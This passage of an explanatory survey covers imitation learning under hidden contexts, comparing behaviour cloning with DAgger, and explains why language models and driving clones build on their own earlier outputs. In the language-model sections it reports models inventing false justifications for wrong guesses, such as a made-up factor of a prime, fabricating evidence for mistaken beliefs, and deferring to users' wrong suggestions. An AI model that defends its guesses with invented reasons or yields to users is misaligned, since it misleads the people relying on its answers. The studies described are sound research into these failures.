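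Performance here is the average imitation gap, the difference in total reward between expert and imitator divided by the number of steps T. As T grows, the gap has these limits:

on-policy: average gap ≤ H × ε_on(∞)

off-policy: average gap ≤ Σ [ε_off(t) + δ(t)], summed over all steps t

The on-policy error, ε_on(t), measures how far the imitator's action at step t differs from the expert's on histories the imitator produced, and it settles at ε_on(∞). The off-policy error, ε_off(t), measures the same difference on histories the expert produced. The term δ(t) is the error that remains because the history has not yet revealed the context.

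In a long episode, only late errors matter much in the on-policy bound. To prove the bound, we calculate the loss each action in the imitator's own run would cause if the expert took over at the next step. This loss is at most H per mistake. If the imitator makes the equivalent of 50 full mistakes while it identifies the context and none afterwards, its total loss is at most 50H. Over 10,000 steps, that averages at most 0.005H per step, and the average keeps shrinking as the episode gets longer.

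The proof for the clone uses the expert's run instead. At each step, it bounds the reward lost by letting the clone choose one action and then continue alone. Because the clone may never recover, a single mistake can lose up to T, the reward for the entire episode. Dividing by T to get an average only cancels this factor, so every error still counts in full in the sum, including errors from the first few steps, when the clone could not yet have known the right action.

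An upper bound can't show that cloning must fail, so Swamy and colleagues add an example. A walker on a clifftop falls at step t with probability 1/(t + 1) and gets no reward afterwards. Its error at each step shrinks towards zero, but the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without bound, and the chance that it is still on the cliff after a thousand steps is about one in a thousand. This is weak support for the point about hidden contexts, because the example doesn't have one. The fall is also irreversible, so a walker that made these errors would fail however it had been trained. The bandit is more convincing because only the clone's own inference stops it from changing arms.

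Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) are similarly cautious in *To Distill or Decide?* about a related problem in which the imitator sees the state through noisy observations. They agree that a clone learns a different policy from an on-policy imitator because the clone conditions on its own past actions, but say it might still satisfy the same performance guarantee. Proving that the two methods differ in this guarantee would probably require an assumption such as recoverability.

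### Running at an unknown speed

Swamy and colleagues also tested the idea on two simulated robots. The HalfCheetah, a flat, two-legged runner, had to run at a target speed drawn anew for each episode. The expert knew the target speed, while the imitator saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow. With the Ant, a four-legged robot, the imitator had no information about the target speed for the first 200 steps and then learned it exactly.

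Each robot had four imitators, two trained by cloning and two with DAgger. In each pair, one imitator received only the current state, and the other also received the last few states and actions. On both robots, adding history lowered the clone's reward. DAgger showed no such sharp drop, and its imitator with history eventually predicted the expert's actions on its own runs more accurately than the one without.

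The comparison is flawed because DAgger had more data. The clones learned from 25 demonstrations. On the HalfCheetah, DAgger started with the same 25 and then received the expert's labels for nine further rounds of 20 runs each, so it saw about eight times as many runs for the same amount of computation. The extra runs included situations that only a clumsy imitator gets into, so DAgger's advantage might come from practising recovery, which has nothing to do with hidden contexts.

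Vuorio and colleagues found evidence for this explanation when they tried to repeat the HalfCheetah result. They gave the clone unlimited fresh demonstrations, and it did as well as DAgger. When they then made the too-fast-or-too-slow indicator random 20% of the time, the clone did much worse than DAgger, even with unlimited demonstrations.

The two results fit the bandit calculation, although a running robot is far more complicated than a five-armed bandit. A reliable indicator lets the clone correct a wrong guess about the speed. When the indicator is unreliable, the expert's smooth acceleration is the better clue in the recordings, so the clone learns to extrapolate from it and later does the same with its own accidental changes of speed.

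### Working out the context without the expert

Vuorio and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't require querying an expert. In their example, drivers slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice, although they can't see any. A clone with a memory but no forecast may infer from its own high speed that there is no ice, since the recorded drivers went fast only when the road was safe. It should instead infer the state of the road from how the car responds to the brakes and steering wheel.

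Their method trains this inference separately from the driving. The imitator first acts in the environment while the hidden variable changes from episode to episode. One network, the encoder, reads the run so far and produces a belief about a code that stands for the hidden variable. A second network uses the code, the present state and the action to predict the next state. Training adjusts both to make the following quantity as large as possible:

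average of log p(next state | state, action, code) − β × KL(belief now ‖ belief one step earlier)

The first term rewards codes that help predict what the environment will do. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, so the second term penalises changes of belief that don't improve the predictions. β sets the size of the penalty.

The formula has no term for the probability of the actions, because the imitator chose them without knowing the hidden variable. An optimally trained encoder therefore learns the intervening form of the belief, introduced in the two-box game, without anyone having to delete the action term by hand.

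In the second stage, the encoder assigns a code to each of the expert's recordings, and a policy network learns to copy her actions given the state and the code. When the imitator acts, it alternates between updating its code and acting as the expert would under that code. In the lunar lander task, where the controls may be swapped, it fires an engine, observes which way the craft turns, and then steers like an expert who knows the wiring. In practice the two stages run at the same time, and the partly trained imitator does the exploring, so the encoder trains on runs like those it will get later.

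The method needed more training than plain cloning on the slot machine. In the control tasks, Vuorio and colleagues don't expect their method to beat DAgger's score, because DAgger also learns from the expert's labels how to recover from situations missing from the recordings. Their method can identify the hidden variable correctly in such a situation and still fail to predict what the expert would do.

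Swamy and colleagues also tested methods that avoid questioning the expert by letting the imitator act in the environment and comparing its overall behaviour with the recordings. They prove a third bound for these methods, as favourable as the on-policy one. A well-known example, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains one network to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the imitator for being indistinguishable. With four times as much data per update as the other methods, GAIL beat plain cloning on the lander but did worse on both running robots. It also failed on the slot machine, because always pulling one arm can earn the highest reward even when the expert varies her choices. The bound assumes that training has succeeded, but in these tests it often hadn't.

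Swamy and colleagues say that a clone must interact with the environment to avoid latching on to its own past actions. This seems too strong, because Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings alone can be enough under strict assumptions. Vuorio and colleagues also describe a practical version, which they expect to be harder to train. It learns a simulator from the recordings, then trains the encoder on simulated runs in which the actions don't depend on the hidden variable. But the proof requires the demonstrator to try every action in every situation, which a careful driver doesn't do, so Swamy and colleagues are probably right about most real recordings.

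### The price of each remedy

The expert in DAgger may be a person or a program. A person has to label thousands of moments in which she wasn't in control, and Shao and colleagues consider such an expert unrealistic in many applications. Cloning first can reduce the number of labels. Douglas and colleagues argue that most of the data is needed to learn the structure of a task, such as the rules of a game, and that recordings can supply that data. The imitator then needs a shorter period of on-policy training to stop treating its own actions as evidence.

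*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that cloning is as good in the worst case as any method that queries the expert, provided the learner can represent her policy. A hidden context breaks that condition. The paper's own result concerns an expert who makes random slips and a learner that should do what she would have done without them. The number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task if the learner has only recordings, but it grows far more slowly if the learner can query the expert. In the bandit, slips helped the clone, but there the aim was only to match the expert, slips included, and the clone's problem was that it gave her choices too much weight.

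DAgger has its own weakness when feedback comes late. Suppose the goal is behind one of three doors, each twenty steps away, and the imitator finds out nothing until it reaches a door. At every position, the expert's labels point to each door in a third of the training games, so DAgger learns to choose a door again at every step, and the imitator wanders between them. A clone picks a door with its first step and keeps going, because in the recordings an expert who set off to the left was heading for the left-hand door. Treating its own action as evidence helps the clone here, since it at least reaches a door. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and reports that it can make DAgger do worse than plain cloning. The problem doesn't show up in the bandit because every pull gives a signal immediately.

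In the proposed remedy, the imitator first makes one or more full attempts. The expert then does a full run with the same hidden door, and the network learns to predict all her actions in that run, given the imitator's earlier attempts. If the imitator has already failed at the left-hand door, the expert's runs lead only to the other two, so the imitator learns to pick one of these and keep to it for the whole attempt. In a simulated task where a robot had to find and lift a cube by touch, without sensing the position of its own arm, this method succeeded about 92% of the time and cloning about 48%.

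The method uses far more demonstrations than a person could give. A standard version of the cube task took about 24,000 expert runs, all by a program that had trained for about eight hours with access to the cube's position. This is modest by the standards of reinforcement learning, which used about 100 million simulated steps on the same task, but it requires a simulator accurate enough for the skill to carry over to a real robot.

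On-policy training also depends on the hidden fact staying the same long enough for the imitator to infer it from the history. Song and colleagues trained imitators for a simulated walker, dog and humanoid, using an expert that knew the exact state of the body. When the bodies moved predictably, DAgger did best on all three, while cloning kept up only on the walker. As they added more random noise to the motors, reinforcement learning without an expert overtook DAgger, and giving DAgger a longer history didn't help. Their theory suggests this is because earlier observations of a body that moves unpredictably soon become a poor guide to its present state, so the imitator can't accurately infer what the expert sees.

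Sometimes an imitator has only recordings to learn from, with no expert to question and no environment to practise in. Shao and colleagues study this case and remove the effect of noise that disturbed the expert's recorded actions. But the policy they aim for is the expert's average action given a history that she produced. An imitator that followed it could still treat its own early guesses as her decisions.

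All the methods that succeed here let the imitator act while it still lacks the expert's knowledge, both in training and in use. In the bandit, a wrong pull loses one reward, and a robot arm that misses its object can try again. Poddar and colleagues warn that their imitators may explore unsafely and suggest adding explicit safety constraints. They also point out that such an imitator gathers information only through actions that the expert would take under some hypothesis. If a map in a side room showed which door was right, the expert would never look at it because she already knows, so the imitator wouldn't learn to look at it either. Similarly, an expert who knows whether a road is icy drives slowly if it is and fast if it isn't. An imitator that doesn't know, and copies one or the other at random, will sometimes find out that the road is icy by driving fast on it.

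## Language models that build on their own mistakes

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is added to the input the model uses to predict the next one, so the model continues from its own past actions. People wrote most of the text it learned from, and they often knew more than they wrote down. Someone who writes "No, that number is not prime" has probably found a factor. A model may write the same words as a guess, but it then has to continue from a sentence that people usually follow with a factor.

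### A wrong answer and then the reasons for it

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of this with OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, using three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, and it always was. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. The third listed twelve flights among fourteen cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible.

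ChatGPT and GPT-4 began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. Models like these can't reliably test whether a number is prime or trace a route in the single step they take to produce one token, so the first word was often a guess. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong, and GPT-4 got 83% wrong.

Every wrong answer came with a justification. GPT-4 wrote, for example, that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. In a new session, the researchers then asked the same model about the false claim, in this case whether 13 is a factor of 9677. Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of them.

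The prime numbers are the weakest part of this evidence. The right answer to every follow-up question about a factor was "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" to questions about numbers would first deny that a prime number was prime and then appear to recognise its mistake. On the questions about senators and flights, the models went from a wrong "yes" to a correct "no", which a tendency to answer "no" can't explain.

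Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models reason before answering, and error rates fell to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. But GPT-4 still built on the wrong guesses it did make, and about 95% of its remaining mistakes involved a claim that it rejected when asked separately.

Newer models also build on their own mistakes. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes models that state a falsehood in the middle of a long chain of reasoning but get the same point right in isolation. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to block automated programs, and traced each failure to one wrong belief, such as a misread screen. More than four fifths of the reasoning built on a wrong belief, and the models tended to invent evidence for it, especially when they reasoned for longer. Because this analysis covers only failures,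 it can't show how often models correct an early mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives some idea. When the researchers planted an error in a correct chain of reasoning, the model followed it to a wrong answer in 28% of cases, openly corrected it in 27%, and reached the right answer without mentioning it in the other 45%.

### Planting errors in the model's history

To measure how a model's past errors affect it, researchers have to control the number of errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with a task in which every step is easy. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. A turn counts as correct if the total changes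 by the right amount, even if the total was already wrong.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, possibly because the input was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own errors.

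Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes by rewriting the model's past replies so that a chosen share was wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

Larger models were better at handling long histories, but no better at handling errors in them. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but still got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found a related pattern in long factual answers. In a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In one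 with 8 billion, the ratio was 1.71. The larger model still made fewer errors, although they were more clustered. Its chance of a false claim after a true one was 29%, against 74% for the smaller model, so the ratios imply about 50% against 80% after a false one. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable therefore goes too far.

Sinha and colleagues also tried several remedies. Some Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which reinforcement learning has trained them to write out their working before each reply. In this mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier total was wrong. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have this effect. When prompted to re-check their previous total, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking used up the space available for input and they later did worse. The thinking models made mistakes in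 the checking itself and gained almost nothing.

Showing a 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 model only its most recent turns helped, since its context then contained fewer of its own errors. This works for a running total because the latest total already includes everything before it. In a task that depends on information from fifty turns ago, the model would no longer have that information.

The lookup task is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues looked for the same problem in real tasks. They read other researchers' notes on AI agents' failed runs in three tests, which involved searching for information, shopping online and doing household tasks in a text game. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning, but such judgements are subjective.

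Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with thinking turned off, on processing a ledger and numbering each record. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one of its replies so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When every later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. Serval notes that the task required the model to carry the previous count forward, so a careful clerk who trusted her own ledger would have made the same mistake.

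Irrelevant text also disrupted the count, even when it contained nothing false about the count. When Serval put a block of such text before each message, the model miscounted in all 20 runs. In a shorter follow-up, it miscounted in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone, in 19 of 20 when Serval added neutral filler, and in none when a statement of the correct count replaced the filler. But this statement came from the experimenter, who always knew the right number, and giving it only once often had no lasting effect.

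### One generated word in a dialogue

Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant announces cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction to tacos, and then announces cheeseburgers again. They treat the mistake as self-delusion, where the assistant's words are its actions.

Let x₁ be the customer's first message, x₂ the model's reply and x₃ the customer's answer to it. Let θ stand for what the authors of the training text knew and the model does not, in this case what is on the menu. A model that treats the whole conversation as somebody else's text weighs the possible menus by

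P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

If the model produced x₂ itself, the correct weights are

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

As in the two-box game, the intervention removes only the factor for the model's own choice, here its reply.

Say the menu is equally likely to be cheeseburgers or tacos. The staff in the training conversations could see it and named the right dish 95% of the time. Their customers replied "Are you sure?" to 10% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Now a customer asks what's on the menu, the model guesses cheeseburgers, and the customer replies "Are you sure?" The opening question is equally likely with either menu, so it cancels out. The probability of cheeseburgers is

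conditioning: (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.3) = 86%

intervening: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%

If the model then answers as the staff would, it repeats "cheeseburgers" 83% of the time in the first case and 28% in the second. The customer's doubt should have changed its answer, but the model gives more weight to its own guess.

A plain correction, by contrast, should change the model's answer under either conditioning or intervening. Suppose customers replied "No, it's tacos" to half of all wrong answers and to one right answer in a thousand. After that reply, the probability of cheeseburgers drops to 4% under conditioning and 0.2% under intervening. Clear feedback outweighs the delusion, as it does on the slot machine, so self-delusion alone is a poor explanation of Ortega and colleagues' imagined conversation, in which the assistant goes back to cheeseburgers after being told it's wrong.

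The diagnosis fits Zhang and colleagues' questions better, with one change. The input is complete, since the number is in the prompt, but when the model produces its first word it lacks the result of a calculation that the people who wrote its training text had already done. This has the same effect as a hidden fact. Once the model has done the calculation, its answer adds no new information and the two formulas agree, which would explain why step-by-step reasoning helps.

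Chakrabarti found that a model's uncertainty about its next token rose sharply at the start of a false claim and then halved within one token, while its disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. This resembles the two-box game, in which the model is unsure which box to open and then certain that it has found the prize. The quick drop in uncertainty may also just reflect how easy it is to predict the rest of a name or date from its first part.

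In the running-total task, however, the model can see the dictionary and all the words, and each step is easy. If self-delusion is the cause there, the hidden fact must be about the author of the replies rather than the numbers.

### Carelessness, consistency or unfamiliar text

A language model that sees errors in the text so far may infer that the author is careless. Suppose the training text has 99 careful authors, who get 1% of steps wrong, for every careless author, who gets half of them wrong. One error raises the probability that the author is careless from 1% to 34%, and a second error in the next step raises it to 96%. This inference is sound when someone else wrote the text, but it is self-delusion when the model did, because a model that can add correctly would then make mistakes just because its earlier text looks like the work of someone who can't. If this is what happens, past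 errors should lead to new errors of every kind, and errors in the user's messages should have less effect because the user is a different author.

Another possibility is that the model is staying consistent with its earlier answers. People who have given an answer usually go on to support it, so a model trained on their text will too. The new errors should then repeat or defend the old ones, and unrelated steps should be no less accurate. This can also be self-delusion, if the model treats its own "no" as evidence that a factor exists. But the model could simply be continuing a pattern, and its output would look much the same in either case.

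Zhang and colleagues favour a third explanation, known as exposure bias. The model learned to continue text written by people but now has to continue its own, which contains mistakes that people rarely make. The cloned driver who has drifted towards the kerb has the same problem, which can arise without a hidden fact. If they are right, any text unlike the training data will make the model's output worse, whether or not the text is false and whoever wrote it.

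The running-total results count against consistency, because a model that stuck to a wrong total and added the next number correctly would have lost no marks. They fit both other explanations. Serval's irrelevant text did harm without containing any errors, as exposure bias predicts. But after the planted miscount the model kept adding exactly one each time, so it was consistent and not careless, though one error after a hundred correct counts is weak evidence of carelessness.

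*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) provides a sharper test by giving seven small models difficult questions with four possible answers, after a history in which the model appeared to have already given a wrong answer, chosen at random. After ten repetitions of this planted answer, the models repeated it in between 75% and 99% of their mistakes. If the history had only made them careless, they would have picked each of the three wrong answers about equally often, and the planted one would have made up about a third of their mistakes.

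Nam and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems about shapes. A wrong answer lowered accuracy by 37% on average when it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and by 39% when the user suggested it. If the models did worse because they inferred from the wrong reply that its author was careless, the user's wrong suggestion should have lowered accuracy less. However, models also tend to defer to users, which might have made up the difference.

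In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. Across 14 models, the chance of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's reply. The wording was identical, so its strangeness can't explain the difference. Nam and colleagues' result may differ because their models began a new reply in both conditions, while Tsui's had to continue a reply already under way. Tsui says that the design can't separate the effect of whose error it was from the effect of where it came in the conversation.

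Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89% of this gap. Tsui attributes the gap to training examples that rarely show an error followed by a correction. Words such as "wait" and "however" were almost absent from several widely used collections of example answers but common in collections written by reasoning models. Here too, the imitator lacks information that the demonstrator had, because people usually correct their mistakes before anyone else sees the text. But tests with planted errors overstate what a model could fix. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

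None of the three explanations accounts for the results of Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*. They gave reasoning models an incorrect draft solution and asked for a new one. Accuracy fell even when they told the models that the draft was wrong. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the new solutions also became more similar in structure to the draft. A drive for consistency shouldn't favor a draft labeled as wrong, and a draft in ordinary language is not especially strange. The models seem simply to reuse whatever is in their context.

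Repetition of specific errors therefore has the best support when the same question comes up again. Repetition doesn't explain the running totals, and no experiment here separates the effect of carelessness from that of unfamiliar text in that task. An experiment could do so by comparing a history of common human slips with a history of correct but oddly worded replies.

### Training on the model's own attempts

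A model can treat its own words as interventions only if it can tell them from other people's. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a word and its intervened version as two different symbols. Chat models already receive markers that show whose turn it is, and Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that these models can also recognise their own writing. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was less uncertain about the next token when reading its own replies than when reading other models' replies to the same questions. The same model before assistant training showed no such difference. So the model has the information it needs, but recognising a guess as its own should not make it more confident that the guess is true. The extra confidence may be harmless if it only concerns what the model is about to write.

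Reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions itself and receives a reward when it is right, could teach it the right response. Suppose the model guesses and opens with "No, it isn't prime." In the training text, writers who said this had nearly always found a factor, but in the model's own attempts the number often turns out to be prime. Inventing a factor then earns no reward, while stopping to check may earn one. From these rewards, the model learns that its opening words are weak evidence about whether the number is prime. The network on the slot machine learned a similar lesson from the expert's advice under counterfactual teaching.

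The accuracy of Sinha and colleagues' thinking models stayed steady, which supports this, but the researchers suggest that the models may have been unaffected by earlier errors because they ignored them. The software removes a thinking model's earlier working from the history, and the models' new working did not refer back to their earlier totals.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) give indirect support in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and used ordinary supervised learning to train models to spot and correct them. The models hardly improved, even on simple tasks, and often noticed an error of their own but then repeated it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between artificial errors and the ones a model really makes. Reinforcement learning avoids this difference by using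 the model's own attempts.

Results from two other studies seem to conflict with this argument. Tsui reduced the gap between the two positions by 76% with supervised training on 5,306 examples of corrections. Nam and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with planted errors raised accuracy by 43% to 60% over ordinary reinforcement learning. But both tested their models on planted errors, and Nam and colleagues report that their gains did not necessarily carry over when a model had to correct its own successive attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning helped their models little, but this is weak evidence against the argument because that training did not put past errors in the model's history for it to recover from.

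Cheng and colleagues' results are a stronger objection, because all eleven of their models were reasoning models. One wrong draft lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, from 59% to 21% on a set of contest problems. On the same problems, GPT-5 fell from 91% to 85%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. The drafts had little effect on the strongest models, so better training may reduce the problem, but the ability to reason at length is not enough to prevent it. The drafts were also complete attempts at the same problem, which gave the models more to copy than a list of old totals would.

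Models that learn from their own published text have the opposite problem. Ortega and colleagues point out that retraining on such text confirms a model's delusions. If an assistant that can't see the menu publishes guesses about cheeseburgers online, nothing marks them as guesses, and the next model learns from them as if their author had seen the menu. The pages contain no new information about the menu, but they would if people kept only the ones they had checked and found correct, because that selection would depend on what the restaurant was serving.

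## Cars and robots that repeat their last action

Language models repeat their earlier answers, and cloned cars and robots similarly tend to repeat their last action, even when the scene in front of the camera has changed. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) named this the copycat problem, which other researchers call inertia or latching. The clone on the noisy bandit latched on to one arm because it treated its own pulls as evidence about a hidden context. A copycat car can get stuck even when nothing is hidden from it, because a driver's last action is an easy way to predict the next one.

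### Why copying wins

Suppose a driver either brakes or accelerates, and in 98% of recorded frames she does the same as in the frame before. A policy that ignores the road and repeats her previous action is then 98% accurate, on held-out recordings as well as on the training set. When this policy controls a car stopped at a red light, its own previous action is "brake", so it keeps braking after the light turns green and never starts. On the recordings it makes only one mistake at such a light, because the driver accelerates and the policy copies her in the next frame.

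A clone that watches the light but misreads 3% of frames would drive much better than the copycat, but training favours the copycat because the clone is only 97% accurate. More generally, *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) argues that training favours copying when the driver's action changes unpredictably in a smaller share of frames than the best-driving policy gets wrong. The paper acknowledges that this argument isn't rigorous, since a third policy might beat both. But it explains why the problem is worse when driving is smooth or images are hard to interpret.

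The 98% figure is an illustration. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives real figures for 100 hours of recordings from CARLA, a realistic driving simulator in which steering and acceleration each range from −1 to 1. Their combined change from one frame to the next was less than about 0.03 in 69% of frames and more than about 0.3 in only 9%.

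### From an off-road truck to the brake light

Muller, Ben and colleagues (2005) trained a 50-centimetre off-road truck to avoid obstacles by copying a human driver's steering. Spencer and colleagues credit them with being the first to notice how strongly successive actions are correlated. The truck's network saw one pair of camera images at a time, so it had no history to copy from. Later projects that added a history often produced worse driving. De Haan and colleagues reprint figures from Wang and colleagues, who trained two clones in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The clone that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than the one that didn't, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

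A clone can get stuck even when it sees no past frames. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) gave their clone a single image and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a car that was standing still nearly always stayed still in the next frame, so the clone learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. It stopped too often and had trouble setting off again, which they called the inertia problem.

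As a remedy, they also trained the image-processing part of the network to predict the car's speed. This pushes it to learn visual clues to speed, such as free space ahead or the colour of a traffic light, and to depend less on the speed input. The change helped only partly, and adding more recordings did not reliably help either. Most extra hours of driving show the same few simple behaviours, and on unfamiliar streets the clone's performance could get worse as the data grew.

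The dashboard light that de Haan and colleagues describe also puts the previous action into the input. To study this, they added it directly to the input in five control tasks and video games. Given the same demonstrations, clones trained with the previous action did worse than clones trained without it. They needed far more data to catch up, and some never did.

### Finding the causes by trial

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to work out which parts of the input cause the expert's actions and to ignore the rest. Each of n input variables either is a cause or isn't, which makes 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. That is too many to train a policy for each, so they train one network to cover them all. At every training step, the program draws a graph G at random, written as a list of ones and zeros, and blanks out the inputs marked zero. The network predicts the expert's action from the rest:

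π_G(x) = f(x ⊙ G, G)

Here ⊙ means multiplying item by item. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a missing input from one whose actual value is zero.

The program can't tell from the demonstrations which graph is right, because a policy that relies on the brake light fits them well. It therefore intervenes by letting the imitator act under different graphs and recording each run's total reward. Suppose the car has two inputs, the pedestrian and the light, and a run scores 10 points if the car stops for pedestrians and 0 otherwise. The policy that uses only the pedestrian scores 10. The policies that use only the light, both inputs or neither score 0. A linear regression on these four runs gives the pedestrian a weight of +5 and the light a weight of −5, so the program chooses the graph with the pedestrian alone.

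If an expert is available, the program can instead ask her about the situations in which the graphs' predictions differ most, then keep the graph that best matches her answers.

For a car that has to climb a hill and a one-legged hopping robot, tens of trial episodes were enough to identify the true causes. GAIL, which compares overall behaviour with the recordings, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on the hopper. Querying the expert also worked on both tasks, with far fewer queries than DAgger. In Pong, a separate network first compressed each picture into 30 numbers, which left about a billion possible causal graphs. Trial runs still brought the clone up to the level of one that had never seen its previous action. Querying the expert didn't help in the video games.

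The method works best when each input stands for one thing. When de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the hill car's inputs together, the results got worse. Choosing a graph by reward also requires someone to define success, which imitation was meant to avoid. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither rewards nor an expert who answers questions. It varies the state in which the system starts, and the paper proves that under certain assumptions it never discards an input that the expert uses. The method was tested on a pole balanced on a cart and a simple reaching arm, which are both much simpler than a car.

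### How much clones copy

De Haan and colleagues had deliberately included the previous action in the input. In their 2020 paper, Wen and colleagues tested whether clones infer it without being given it. They cloned experts on six simulated robots and gave each clone only the joint positions from the last two time steps. The difference between the two shows how the robot was moving, which the clone needs, but it also contains a good deal of information about the last action.

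To measure copying, they trained one small network on the expert's runs and another on the clone's, each to predict the robot's next action from only its previous nine actions. A clone that copies its past actions should be easier to predict than the expert, and on all six robots it was. The prediction error was about 5 times smaller for the clone of a two-legged walker, 8 times smaller for the hopper and 38 times smaller for the humanoid. The clones that were most predictable relative to their experts also tended to earn the smallest share of the experts' reward. One walker clone kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some clones of a running robot never started moving.

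This is indirect evidence of copying, since a robot that stands still for any other reason is also easy to predict. Chuang and colleagues ran a more direct test. They took moments when a simulated car was moving and its clone had chosen to drive on, and replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, as though the car had been standing still. The current view was unchanged, but an ordinary clone that sees earlier frames now chose to stop in 41% of cases. A few of those stops may be reasonable, because the frozen frames also make the traffic ahead look stationary. But a clone that relied mainly on the scene ahead would stop far less often.

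### Blocking the shortcut

In 2020, Wen and colleagues proposed an adversarial remedy that trains two networks against each other. An encoder turns recent observations into features, and a decoder predicts the expert's action from them. An adversary learns to predict the *previous* action from the same features, while the encoder learns to make that prediction hard.

Removing every trace of the previous action would do damage, because the encoder would have to remove the current action too. A driver who is braking now was very probably braking a moment ago. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the current action as well, so that the encoder learns to remove only the information about the previous action that the current one doesn't already provide. It maximises H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ), the uncertainty that remains about the previous action aₜ₋₁ once the features eₜ and the current action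 aₜ are known.

This method, together with a penalty on the total amount of information in the features, raised the walker's average reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with the expert's 2,428. The hopper's reward rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. The humanoid hardly improved. On the hopper, a version without the extra penalty predicted the expert's held-out actions about ten times worse than the plain clone did, yet earned more than twice the reward. The method did not significantly improve results when the input was images.

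Keyframe weighting, from the 2021 paper by Wen and colleagues, is simpler. They first train a small network, a pure copycat, to predict each action from past actions alone. Where its error is large, the expert has probably reacted to something new, such as a light turning green. They then train the clone on all the recordings but give these frames more weight.

In the traffic-light example, suppose training gives five times the weight to frames in which the driver changes her action, which make up 2% of the data. The copycat's weighted error rises from 2% to about 9%. If the clone that watches the light makes mistakes evenly across frames, its error stays at 3%, so training now favors it.

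On CARLA's hardest set of 100 test drives, with dense traffic, keyframe weighting raised the success rate of a clone with a history from 33% to 43%. This only matched the rate of a clone that saw a single frame, probably because the input already included the car's speed, which was most of what a history could have added. Without the speed, the success rates were 9% for the single-frame clone, 26% for the plain history clone and 37% for the keyframe clone. When Wen and colleagues set the weights too high, the car sometimes failed to keep to its lane. The method would also emphasise any frames in which the recorded action was wrong.

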